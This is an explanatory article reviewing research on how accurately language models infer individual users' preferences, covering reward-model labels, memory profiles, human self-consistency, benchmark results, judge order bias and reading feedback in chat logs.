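# How reliably language models infer what a user prefers, and what their errors do to personalised AI

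## What it means for a language model to judge a person's preferences

AI assistants such as ChatGPT increasingly adapt their answers to each user, which requires some idea of what that user likes. Few people will write out their preferences, so assistants have to rely on what they type anyway, such as questions, complaints, choices between two answers, and changes to a draft. A language model that uses this material to infer that a person prefers one thing to another is a preference judge. Its conclusions are guesses, and researchers have begun to check how often they are right and how the wrong ones affect the assistants that use them.

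Suppose a user asks how a fixed-rate mortgage works, gets an eight-paragraph answer, and replies, "Shorter, please." The user may prefer short answers in general, or may just be in a hurry and want the full explanation later. The problem may also not be length. If the answer explained American mortgages to someone in Leeds, "shorter" may have been the quickest way to complain. The reply fits all three readings. If the user was just in a hurry, a shorter answer solves the immediate problem, even if the model wrongly records a lasting preference for brevity. That error does visible harm only later, when the same user asks about inheritance tax and gets three sentences.

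*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) gives an example of the same error, in which a model inferred from one translation request that the user "is learning French". This is overgeneralisation, which means treating evidence from one occasion as evidence of a lasting trait.

### How an inference takes effect

A developer can use an inferred preference as a training label, for example by recording that the short mortgage answer beat the other one. Thousands of such labels train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. The usual formula sets the probability that answer *a* beats answer *b* at σ(R(*a*) − R(*b*)), where R is the score and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%; a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training raises the scores of winning answers and lowers those of losing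 ones, and the developer then trains the assistant to write answers that score well. One wrong label among thousands barely changes the assistant, but any change affects everyone who uses it, including people who never asked for shorter answers.

A sentence in a user profile affects only that user, but affects them more strongly. For example, the judge may write "prefers short answers", which the system then stores. Zhang and colleagues divide the process into three stages: a model extracts a trait from past conversations, decides whether it is relevant to a new request, and writes an answer that takes it into account. A false trait does no harm while it is unused, but once the system applies it, a single misreading can shorten the user's answers until someone corrects the profile.

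The inference can also serve as a score in an evaluation. A developer with two versions of an assistant uses a preference judge to predict which version's answers users would like better, and releases that version. The judge's errors then affect which version people get, rather than a label or a profile.

AI products in 2026 do all of this. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT builds its memory in a background process that draws on many past chats and covers both stated and implicit preferences. Anthropic's assistant Claude saves communication preferences and working style without being told to, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Some products are personal agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes one, Muse, that acts on details a person mentioned only once, and Infobae's *OpenAI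 lanzó dots* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots learn which format a user prefers from comments and corrections. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that the company may use chats and remembered information to improve its models while a user leaves the relevant setting on, and Meta lets Muse users opt out of training. Neither company specifies whether it turns the material into preference labels.

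OpenAI also scores its memory system. One test it describes checks whether a user who once mentioned being vegetarian gets vegetarian meal suggestions. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the score for taking preferences into account rose from 31.4% to 71.3% across versions of the system. A test like this measures whether ChatGPT applied a preference the user had already revealed, not whether the user liked the resulting answer better.

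### Whose judgement counts as right

Checking a preference judge requires someone to label the correct answer. A first-person label comes from the user, as when the mortgage customer picks the short answer over the long one or rates them both. A third-party label comes from anyone else, typically a paid annotator who reads the exchange and decides what the user probably wanted. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) made this distinction for personalised AI in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* and treated first-person labels as the gold standard.

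An annotator's judgment of what a user prefers can differ from the user's own because the annotator lacks most of what the user knows. Dong and colleagues give the example of a profile that lists someone's job as doctor, which tells a reader little about their favourite drink. They also had crowd workers read profiles of people who had answered an opinion survey and judge which of two answers each person had chosen. By majority vote of three, the workers were right on 190 of 300 items, or 63.3%, where random guessing would give about 50%. GPT-4 got 187 right from the same profiles. A model judge could therefore agree closely with human annotators and still be wrong about the users about a third of the time, because the annotators were wrong that often.

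An outsider may also be answering a different question. A patient may prefer the comforting reply while a nurse, asked what suits that patient, picks the blunt one, and neither is mistaken. A judge's agreement with the nurse is useful to know, but it is no evidence that the judge can tell what the patient likes.

Whichever label serves as the standard, some inferred labels will disagree with it, and the share that do is the error rate, ε. The same ε can describe random or systematic errors, which have very different effects. Random errors, such as missing a joke or misreading a typo, are independent of one another and fall in both directions, so further evidence tends to cancel them out. Systematic errors fall in the same direction each time. If the judge takes every "shorter, please" from a hurried user as a lasting preference, ten more hurried exchanges will make the wrong conclusion look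 better supported.

### Accuracy and agreement beyond chance

Accuracy, the share of judgements that match the label, is the obvious measure and is easy to inflate. If users like 80 answers out of 100, a judge that calls every answer "liked" without reading any of them is 80% accurate. The score from always choosing the more common outcome is called the majority baseline, and an accuracy figure means little without it.

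Cohen's kappa (κ) subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. Write p_o for the observed agreement. Write p_e for the agreement to expect if judge and user each kept their own proportions of "liked" and "disliked" but dealt them out at random. Then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

For the judge that always answers "liked", p_e is 1.00 × 0.80 + 0.00 × 0.20 = 0.80. Observed agreement is also 0.80, so κ is 0. A judge that reads the answers might correctly label 70 of the 80 liked ones and 10 of the 20 disliked ones, which again makes 80 right out of 100. It gives the label "liked" 80 times in all, so p_e is 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68, and κ is 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

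| | Always says "liked" | Reads the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Liked answers recognised | 80 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Disliked answers recognised | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 80% | 68% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.375 |

A developer looking for dissatisfied users would find none with the judge that always outputs "liked" and half of them with the other. For comparison, the annotators Zhang and colleagues hired to check extracted traits agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.314.

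One weakness of kappa is that it depends on the mix of cases. A judge that correctly identifies 90% of liked answers and 90% of disliked ones has a kappa of 0.80 when the two are equally common, but about 0.43 when users like 95% of answers. Kappas from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable. Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge more often mistakes liked answers for disliked ones or the reverse, so a reader needs the counts of each error as well.

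*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) makes it possible to test a model's judgements against people's own reported preferences. For the study, researchers at Cambridge, Stanford and three other universities had 87 people compare pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. One answer in each pair drew on the person's stored memories and the other did not. When people had a strong preference, they chose the memory-based answer 45.0% of the time, so always predicting the other answer would be right 55.0% of the time. GPT-5.2, given the query, the memories and both answers, was right 58.1% of the time.

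When the researchers showed GPT-5.2 each pair in both orders and combined the verdicts, accuracy was 57.9%, and the model chose the memory-based answer 67.2% of the time. These figures imply a kappa of about 0.19. In roughly 32 of every 100 comparisons, the model chose the memory-based answer when the user preferred the other one, and in roughly 10 it did the reverse. Random errors would have split far more evenly. A developer who used this judge to choose between a more and a less personalised assistant would tend to pick the more personalised one, regardless of what users preferred. The researchers had selected pairs in which memory made a substantial difference, so the size of this bias may not carry over to everyday answers, where memory often changes little.

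### How consistent people are with themselves

Some of the shortfall comes from people's own inconsistency. Ten participants in the same study returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better. Some mismatches may not be reversals, since a change from "slightly better" to "about the same" would also count as inconsistent. With only ten people, the overall figure could easily be off by ten points. Still, preference drift, a real change in what someone wants, is unlikely to explain mismatches in about a third of comparisons after only three days.

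A judge can't reliably predict a label that the person would not reliably repeat. The highest accuracy it can reach depends on why the person's labels vary. Suppose the person has a settled preference on every pair and reports it correctly with probability *r* each time. Two reports match if both are correct or both are wrong, which has probability *r*² + (1 − *r*)². If *r* is 0.8, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, the observed rate, and a judge that always predicted the person's settled preference would match 80% of the labels. At the other extreme, suppose the person is certain about 36% of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest. The repeat rate is again 68% (36% plus half of 64%), but the best possible judge would match only 68% of the labels. The same reasoning puts the maximum accuracy for strong preferences between 74% and 85%.

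In the study's best result, a model trained on some participants' choices predicted others' strong preferences with 72.8% accuracy. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* presents this as approaching the 73.9% repeat rate. If people choose at random between the pairs they are unsure of, the model has almost no room to improve. But it could still gain about twelve percentage points if people have settled leanings and report them carelessly.

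Larger datasets show the same inconsistency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, for near-identical items rated by the same person. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on human preference labels.) In 136 of 683 such pairs (19.9%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues think this annotator had no preference and gave a number only because the form required one. In other cases, people seem to have formed an opinion on the spot. One person gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model both 87 and 54, and may have found it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

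In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, Ghafouri and colleagues found signs that this inconsistency is not random. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of this link may arise simply because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. But if inconsistent annotators do tend to be more lenient, collecting more of their ratings will not remove that bias, and a judge that learned to match their ratings perfectly would reproduce it.

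## Predicting a person's choice from a description or from past choices

Even when people answer consistently, their choices are hard to predict from little information about them. In 2024 Dong and colleagues gave language models a short description of a real person and asked which of two texts was that person's or which one they preferred. The descriptions listed facts such as age, sex, education, religion and income. GPT-4 did best on average, with accuracy ranging from 95% on the easiest of four datasets to 59% on the hardest, where guessing would score 50%.

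| Dataset | What GPT-4 had to pick | Accuracy | Share of cases with high stated confidence | Accuracy on those cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | The post this person wrote | 95% | 46% | 94% |
| PRISM | The chatbot answer this person rated higher | 73% | 12% | 91% |
| OpinionQA | The survey answer this person gave | 64% | 16% | 80% |
| Empathetic Conversations | The essay this person wrote about a news story | 59% | 1% (4 cases) | 100% |

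The 95% is the least informative of these figures. The Reddit posts come from a dataset designed to test whether a model can infer personal facts from someone's writing, so one of the two texts often contains details that identify its author. Dong and colleagues compare the task to matching "I enjoy outdoor activities" with "I love hiking", which is closer to reading comprehension than to predicting taste. The essays had the opposite problem, because most people wrote much the same thing in response to distressing news stories.

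PRISM comes closest to what an AI assistant has to do, but the 73% accuracy there overstates the judge's ability. Dong and colleagues left out pairs that the person had scored within ten points of each other on a 100-point scale, so GPT-4 had to predict only fairly clear preferences. Without any description of the person, accuracy on PRISM was still 68.5%, about four points lower, so most of the judge's success there came from spotting the answer that most people would prefer. Removing the description lowered accuracy by six points on OpinionQA and nine on the essays. The paper attributes this comparison to another model, Command R+, but the accuracies with a description are identical to GPT-4's.

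The facts in a description are often irrelevant to the question, as in the example of the doctor's favourite drink. Dong and colleagues call this underlying problem persona sparsity. A more capable model can't recover information that the description leaves out.

### Asking the judge how sure it is

Even if a description is only sometimes enough to predict a person's choice, a judge would still be useful if it could identify those cases. Dong and colleagues asked each model to rate its certainty in its choice from 1 to 100, and set the threshold for high confidence at 80. On PRISM, GPT-4 was 91% accurate above the threshold and 70% accurate below it. On OpinionQA, the figures were 80% and 60%.

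However, only 120 of 991 cases on PRISM and 480 of 3,015 on OpinionQA qualify. A developer who kept only the confident PRISM labels would discard about seven in every eight.

Filtering by confidence may also keep the wrong labels for personalisation. Dong and colleagues repeated the test with descriptions that gave only the person's religion. On OpinionQA, the number of cases in which GPT-4 was confident fell from 480 to 10, as it should if confidence depends on knowing something about the person. On PRISM it fell only from 120 to 92, and GPT-4 was still right on 88% of those. Knowing someone's religion can hardly have helped GPT-4 predict which chatbot answer they would like, so one answer was probably so much better that almost anyone would have picked it. Filtering by confidence would then keep the comparisons on which people agree and remove many of those on which they differ.

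A confidence threshold also has to suit the model, because calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of judgements that are right, varied widely between models. GPT-3.5 gave high confidence scores on 2,890 of 2,992 survey questions and was right on 57% of them, slightly less often than on the rest. Command R+ reached the threshold on only 2 of 3,015. A score of 80 can therefore mean different levels of accuracy in different models, and a developer needs some first-person labels to measure the accuracy of each. Models rarely declared a tie when allowed to, so that option could not replace a confidence threshold.

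The crowd workers who read the survey respondents' profiles also had difficulty predicting their choices. The workers' majority vote was right 63% of the time, about the same as GPT-4's 62%, but individually they were right only 59.6% of the time. On the cases where each was confident, GPT-4 scored 79% (48 cases) and the workers 71% (42 cases), a gap that could easily be chance with so few cases. The similar overall scores suggest that the profiles limited accuracy more than the readers did.

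A model's agreement with people other than the user does not show that it has inferred the user's preferences correctly. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine computer science graduate students read users' profiles, then chose the more personalised and useful answer from pairs written for those users. The researchers collected 419 judgements and combined them by majority vote. A model judge agreed with the majority choice in 90% of cases (Cohen's kappa 0.80). The students were not the users, so they and the model could have drawn the same mistaken conclusions from the profiles.

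### Learning from a rater's earlier judgements

A person's past choices should reveal more about their preferences than their age and religion do, provided that people's tastes differ. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 frequent users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for one. They then compared each user's ranking with the one based on everyone's votes. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the average match was 0.43 under Elo and 0.04 under Bradley–Terry, two standard ranking methods.

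Those numbers probably exaggerate the differences. The average user submitted 59 queries, and the study covered 20 models, so a typical model appeared about six times in a user's record. Rankings based on so little data would disagree with the overall order even if everyone had the same taste. The results also depend heavily on the ranking method, since the same votes gave 0.43 with one method and 0.04 with another. Still, the overall ranking is clearly an unreliable guide to what any one user likes.

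*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, July 2026) tested prediction from past judgements. In the study, 32 trained annotators made 4,200 judgements about pairs of chatbot replies, half on which reply was more helpful and half on which was less harmful. They could choose either reply or "neutral". Software recorded what they opened, in what order and for how long. Afterwards the annotators watched a replay of their own session and explained their decisions aloud.

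The system, PersonaJudge, predicts a new judgement in two steps. A language model first uses several of the annotator's earlier judgements, some neutral and some not, to predict whether the annotator would prefer either of the new replies. If so, it uses earlier judgements in which the annotator picked a side to predict which reply they would pick now. Handling the neutral option separately matters because annotators chose it often, on 44% of the harmlessness comparisons and 31% of the helpfulness ones.

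He and colleagues drew the examples from 40 of each annotator's judgements and tested the predictions on another 60. They varied the model, the number of examples (one, two, four or eight) and what accompanied each example. Guessing at random among three options would score 33%.

| What the model received | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier judgements | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Earlier judgements | 48.9% | 50.1% |
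| Earlier judgements and interface logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Earlier judgements, logs and spoken reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |
| Earlier judgements and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Recommended setting: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight examples with reasons | 58.1% | 55.8% |

All rows but the last are averages across four models, and those with examples also average over the number of examples. The recommended setting was more accurate than the same model without examples, by 9.9 points on harmlessness (58.1% against 48.2%) and 5.8 on helpfulness (55.8% against 50.0%). He and colleagues chose this setting from 64 combinations using the same judgements on which they report its accuracy, which tends to overstate how accurate it would be on new data. The average gain across all 64 was 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might do better.

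Spoken reasons probably helped because annotators put their criteria into words. If someone explains that they rejected a reply because it gave medical advice without a warning, a model can apply the same test to the next pair. A log shows only that they spent forty seconds on the reply, which could mean interest, confusion or an interruption. He and colleagues limit their conclusion about logs to the raw sequences of events they used, since summaries such as total reading time might work better. Reasons also took roughly five times as long to collect as logs. That is practical with paid annotators, but few people using an assistant will watch a replay and explain their choices, whereas any app can log clicks.

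To measure how much of the gain depended on using the annotator's own examples, He and colleagues replaced them with someone else's. Accuracy fell by about three points on harmlessness and four on helpfulness, so the examples carried some information about the individual, but not much. PersonaJudge did not significantly outperform always predicting the annotator's most common label.

The same swap can show that personalisation has almost no effect on the quality of what a model selects. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested several reward models that learn settings for each user from that user's labelled choices. Each model picked the best of 64 candidate texts, and its pick was scored against a reference text using a standard measure of word overlap. Giving one user another user's settings changed that score by at most 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1.

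PersonaJudge predicted some annotators much more accurately than others, with average accuracy for individuals ranging from 38% to 57% on harmlessness and from 39% to 66% on helpfulness. Annotators who often chose "neutral" were harder to predict, especially on helpfulness, where the correlation between neutral choices and accuracy was −0.89. Annotators who often disagreed with their colleagues were also harder to predict. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, PersonaJudge predicted the exact label about 36% of the time. He and colleagues point out that always predicting the majority's choice would score zero on those cases. However, a random guess among three labels would score 33%.

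Part of the difficulty may come from inconsistent annotators. Someone who picks "neutral" when undecided might choose differently next week, and He and colleagues did not ask anyone to repeat their judgements. But if the unusual opinions are real, the judge systematically does worst for the people whose tastes differ most from everyone else's, and these people have the most to gain from personalisation.

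### When more choices stop helping

PersonaJudge improved with up to four examples and then levelled off. We can't tell from real people's choices whether the judge had stopped learning or the remaining errors came from human inconsistency. Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, removed that ambiguity by simulating investors who follow a known formula exactly.

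Each simulated investor splits a budget between two assets. One pays out in one of two equally likely situations and the other pays out in the other. The investor values the result at

U = w · u(larger payout) + (1 − w) · u(smaller payout), where w = 1 / (2 + β).

The function u determines ordinary risk aversion, which is how quickly extra money loses its value to the investor. β measures disappointment aversion, the extra weight the investor gives to the worse result. Both results count equally when β = 0, while the worse one gets about 66% of the weight when β = 0.9. A language model sees up to 125 of an investor's past choices, but not the formula, and recommends how the investor should split the budget at 25 new sets of prices.

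For an investor with fairly typical preferences, GPT-5's recommendations were on average within 5% of the ideal split after five past choices, and they were no closer after 125. The same was true for most other kinds of investor. GPT-5 did learn strong risk aversion from longer histories, but it mostly failed to learn disappointment aversion, and its recommendations stayed close to those for someone without it (β = 0). In some cases, a long history led it to recommend an almost equal split over a wide range of prices, whether or not that suited the investor.

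Kim and colleagues gave the same histories to three standard statistical methods, and all three kept improving between 5 and 125 choices, so the data contained the evidence GPT-5 needed. Claude also learned both kinds of aversion across most of the range, while Gemini improved mainly for investors with high disappointment aversion. GPT-5's remaining error is therefore systematic, and another hundred observations would not remove it. A developer can check for this kind of error with little effort by comparing a model judge with a simple statistical method on the same choices.

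### Predicting what someone wants from their questions

An assistant more often has a person's earlier questions, and whatever they wrote about their situation, than a table of their choices. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of material to test reward models. Each of its 2,830 questions comes from a different user and has about five criteria drawn from what that user said they needed. For one question about a problem at work, the criteria included advice on communicating with a supervisor.

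Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to every question: a "chosen" answer, for which it received the user's criteria and had to meet them, and a "rejected" answer, which had to avoid them. Five annotators checked the answers, and the researchers had unsatisfactory ones rewritten. On a five-point scale for meeting the user's criteria, chosen answers averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 and rejected ones between 1.4 and 1.5. A reward model gets a pair right if it prefers the chosen answer.

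The highest accuracy was 75.94%, which Gemini 3 Flash reached on questions about lifestyle and personal development. It scored 72.4% on arts and entertainment and 75.5% on society and culture. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 65% and 74%.

The models reached these figures without seeing anything about the user except the current question. Ma and colleagues left out the user's history because ordinary reward models aren't trained to use it, and adding it in raw form made them less accurate. The 75.94% therefore shows how accurate a model can be using general good sense when it knows nothing else about the person. For example, a model can favour advice on how to approach a supervisor without knowing who asked, because that advice would help most people with a problem at work.

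When Gemini 3 Flash was also given the user's criteria, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%, so the hard part is inferring the criteria rather than applying them. Ma and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the criteria for the current question from a user's history. Giving those predictions to the reward models reversed the drop in scores caused by the raw history, and often raised scores above those achieved without any history.

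The chosen and rejected answers also differ in ways that have little to do with the user. Annotators rated the rejected answers somewhat less helpful in general (4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, against 4.9 to 5.0). A simple classifier that used only features such as sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of common words could identify the chosen answer up to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that style alone does not solve the test. They also had another model reword all the answers, which changed accuracy by at most about two points. But rewording doesn't remove the difference in general helpfulness, which probably explains some of the margin above 50%. The users also never compared the two answers, so the benchmark measures whether a judge favours what people said they needed, which may not be what they would have picked.

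The 75.94% result dates from April 2026, and the test doesn't rule out higher scores. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) has since used the benchmark to test newly trained judges. Progress on related tests has been incremental. *P-GenRM* describes a reward model that writes out a persona and scoring criteria before it judges, and also uses the preferences of similar users. The model achieved the best results on widely used benchmarks for personalised reward models, with an average improvement of about 2.3%.

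### When the judge disagrees with itself

Every accuracy figure so far comes from asking the judge in one way. If different wording would change the verdict, part of the apparent preference reflects how the question was worded rather than what the person prefers.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested six models in August 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave the models a written description of someone's preferences and asked them about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The models had to estimate the most this person would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change before the person was indifferent between it and another.

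The answers should fit together. Suppose a judge estimates that a traveller would pay at most $200 for room A and $260 for room B, and the rooms cost $150 and $180. Room A is then worth $50 more than it costs and room B $80 more. Asked directly, the judge should put B's possible price rise at $30. In general, if U(A) and U(B) are the most the person would pay and p and q are the listed prices, the rise should be

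(U(B) − q) − (U(A) − p).

A negative answer would mean that the traveller prefers A after all.

Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers so that random variation would largely cancel. They then looked for the set of values, one for each item, that best reproduced the averages. This is a utility function in its most permissive form, since it assumes nothing about why one room is worth more than another. It does assume that a dollar is worth the same to the person throughout.

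For five of the six models, no such set of values fitted in any of the nine combinations of product and description. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, none fitted in four of the nine. The typical mismatch was between 2% and 6% of the listed price for flights and apartments, and between 19% and 45% for hotels. The hotel test had only three rooms at three prices each, which may partly explain the larger mismatch. Depending on the model, its answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers in 1 to 6 of 48 pairs. In those cases, an agent shopping for the traveller would book a different room depending on how its developer had phrased the question.

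A judge's answers could be perfectly coherent and still wrong about the traveller every time, and people also contradict themselves when they price things. Ford and colleagues collected no human answers, so they can't say which kind of question gets closer to the truth or whether people would do better. But if the traveller has a stable value for each room, contradictory answers can't both be right, and averaging more repetitions of either question won't reveal the mistake.

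The order in which a judge reads two answers can affect its choice as much as the wording of the question. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, measured this effect in October 2026 while building a test for AI tutors. Their judge, gpt-6-luna, read a profile of an invented student and chose between two explanations in different teaching styles. It saw each pair in four arrangements, which varied which explanation came first and which was labelled A, and answered four times per arrangement.

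The judge favoured the same explanation in all four versions for only 54% to 55% of pairs. Swapping the labels had little effect, but swapping the order had a considerable one. On average, the judge favoured whichever explanation came first, enough to turn an even choice into a roughly 56% to 62% chance of choosing the first. Repeating a question in the same form would not have revealed this, because the judge's repeated answers were very stable.

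Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes a constant bias towards the first answer, but not order effects that differ between comparisons. Puech and colleagues found that the averaged results measured a student's overall taste across a session very reliably (0.94 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect) and its variation from question to question less reliably (0.82 to 0.87). The judge is therefore more reliable about whether a student generally likes worked examples than about whether they want one now. Averaging doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, GPT-5.2 predicted real users' choices no better after seeing both orders than before.

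The students were invented, so they couldn't state their own preferences. Two of the researchers instead read the profiles and judged 204 of the comparisons. The model agreed with one of them 74% of the time and with the other 73%, while the two agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. This puts the model on a par with a careful stranger, as GPT-4 was in 2024. Its confidence was informative but not equally reliable at every level. When it gave an answer at least an 80% chance, the researchers picked that answer 81% of the time. But when its confidence was between 70% and 90%, averaging 80%, they agreed with it only 66% of the time.

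A second model judge agreed with gpt-6-luna on 81% of the same comparisons, more often than the two humans agreed with each other, but it matched the humans no better than gpt-6-luna did. Adding judges may not help, because a majority vote cancels mistakes that the judges make independently but not the ones they share. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of people's preferences among chatbot answers that contain advertising, a majority vote of eight models predicted the human labels less well than Qwen3-8B, a single small model trained on human preferences.

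## Reading approval and complaint in chat logs

The preference judges discussed so far had to predict what people would choose. In a chat log, the user has often already reacted to an answer, so the judge only has to interpret the reaction. Reactions that show how satisfied users are, without anyone asking for a rating, are called implicit feedback. They include edits and clicks, but many are ordinary messages such as "Shorter, please."

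To learn from a message such as "Shorter, please", a system must detect that the message is about the previous answer and isn't simply a new request. It must also work out what the user thought of that answer, for instance that it was wrong or too long. Finally, it must recognise whether a new answer solves the problem. Even a system that interprets "Shorter, please" correctly can choose the wrong revision if its judge scores long answers higher.

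### Finding feedback in a conversation

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback in two public collections of conversations. WildChat holds chats with GPT models that people could use for free if they shared their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, where many people are testing the models rather than using them for everyday tasks. Liu, Zhang and Choi sorted users' messages into six categories, following a scheme from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024). The examples below are invented replies to an answer about mortgages.

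| Category | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feedback | Praises the answer | "Great, that's clear" |
| Rephrasing | Words the same request differently | "I meant a mortgage in England" |
| Complaint with correction | Says what is wrong and how to fix it | "No, my deposit is 10%, not 20%" |
| Complaint without correction | Says only that something is wrong | "That can't be right" |
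| Request for clarification | Asks for something the answer left out | "What does APR mean?" |
| No feedback | Moves on | "Now write an email to my landlord" |

These categories record whether an answer fell short and whether the user supplied a fix. They don't record whether the wish will last.

Earlier labels covered only some messages in each conversation. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. Two of them labelled about half of the conversations independently. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on all six categories, so people can do this task fairly consistently.

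GPT-4o-mini did much worse. When it read full conversations, 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback (precision), and it flagged only 36% of the messages that contained feedback (recall). On short excerpts, precision was 100% and recall was 69%. Each excerpt was a request, an answer and a reply that always contained feedback, so the model had few chances to flag a message wrongly.

The accuracy figures for full conversations may be unreliable. GPT-4o-mini reportedly got 42% of messages right when it had to say whether they contained feedback, but 55% when it also had to say whether the feedback was positive or negative. These figures can't both be correct if they come from the same answers and labels, because every correct answer to the harder question is also correct for the easier one. Still, the more detailed results are also poor, with a precision of 30% for negative feedback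 and 26% for positive.

Approval and complaint are hard to read in chat logs partly because researchers disagree about what counts as feedback. In the WildChat conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from the same collection. It found no explicit feedback in about 82% of them, negative feedback in 17% and positive feedback in 1%. *WildFeedback* (2024) reports feedback in about 12.8% of WildChat's multi-turn conversations.

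Detection errors alone probably don't explain differences this large. If a user asks what APR means, the question counts as negative feedback under the scheme above, because the answer should have explained the term. Peng and colleagues treat relevant follow-up questions as a sign of engagement, and so as mild approval. The same message could therefore lower an answer's score in one dataset and raise it in another.

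### What newer models can detect

Language models often agree well with people who read the same conversations. In *WildFeedback*, GPT-4 and expert annotators reached a kappa of 0.69 on signs of satisfaction and 0.50 on signs of dissatisfaction, similar to the agreement among the annotators themselves. For *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), researchers reviewed a DeepSeek model's satisfaction scores by hand and agreed with more than 87% of them. The researchers looked for cues that a model might also use, such as the words "don't" and "no", complaints about errors, and thanks.

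*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) checked a GPT-5 model's feedback labels in 90 conversations. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.80 for messages without feedback and 0.78 for explicit praise. However, a language model played the user in 60 of these conversations, and simulated users praise answers far more often than real ones do. The other categories, including complaints, were too rare to score reliably.

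All these labels come from third parties. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) instead used 107 English ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves marked the answers that dissatisfied them. The task was to tell from a user's next message whether the user had marked the previous answer. About 17.8% of the 824 messages followed a marked answer.

Each method ranked messages by how likely they were to follow a disappointing answer, and the researchers scored it by its average precision down the list. A random order would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26%, with or without two examples. A much smaller model trained on some of the messages scored 33%, though it may have benefited from training on other messages from the test conversations. GPT-5.1's score would also be lower if it gave only yes-or-no answers, because it couldn't then rank the messages finely.

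The examples suggest why the task is hard. One user asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop, then replied "SHORTER", and was indeed dissatisfied. Another asked for ten more unusual uses for a brick and then typed "5 more", which looks like a sign of satisfaction, but this user had also marked the answer as disappointing. In a smaller set of Japanese conversations, someone corrected the assistant with "No, that's the one currently airing" but was not dissatisfied.

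GPT-5.1's score fell to 20%, barely above chance, when it was shown the assistant's answer as well as the user's reply. Saito and colleagues suggest that the model mistook changes of topic for complaints. In one case, the assistant discussed how to implement a search function, and the user replied with a line of code from a different part of the program. GPT-5.1 classed the reply as dissatisfied only when it could see the answer.

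Knowing how a person rated earlier answers helps a model predict which later answers will disappoint them. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, collected ratings from 90 people of 6,474 answers in Chinese conversations about planning meals, gifts, trips and courses of study. Judge models predicted each rating from the conversation up to and including the answer, without the user's reply. Judges given no information about the user had F1 scores of 0.17 to 0.30 for identifying disappointing answers. A judge using the same model, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.37 when it was also given a summary of the person's earlier ratings and what had separated good answers from bad ones, and its scores were adjusted to match how generously that person usually rated.

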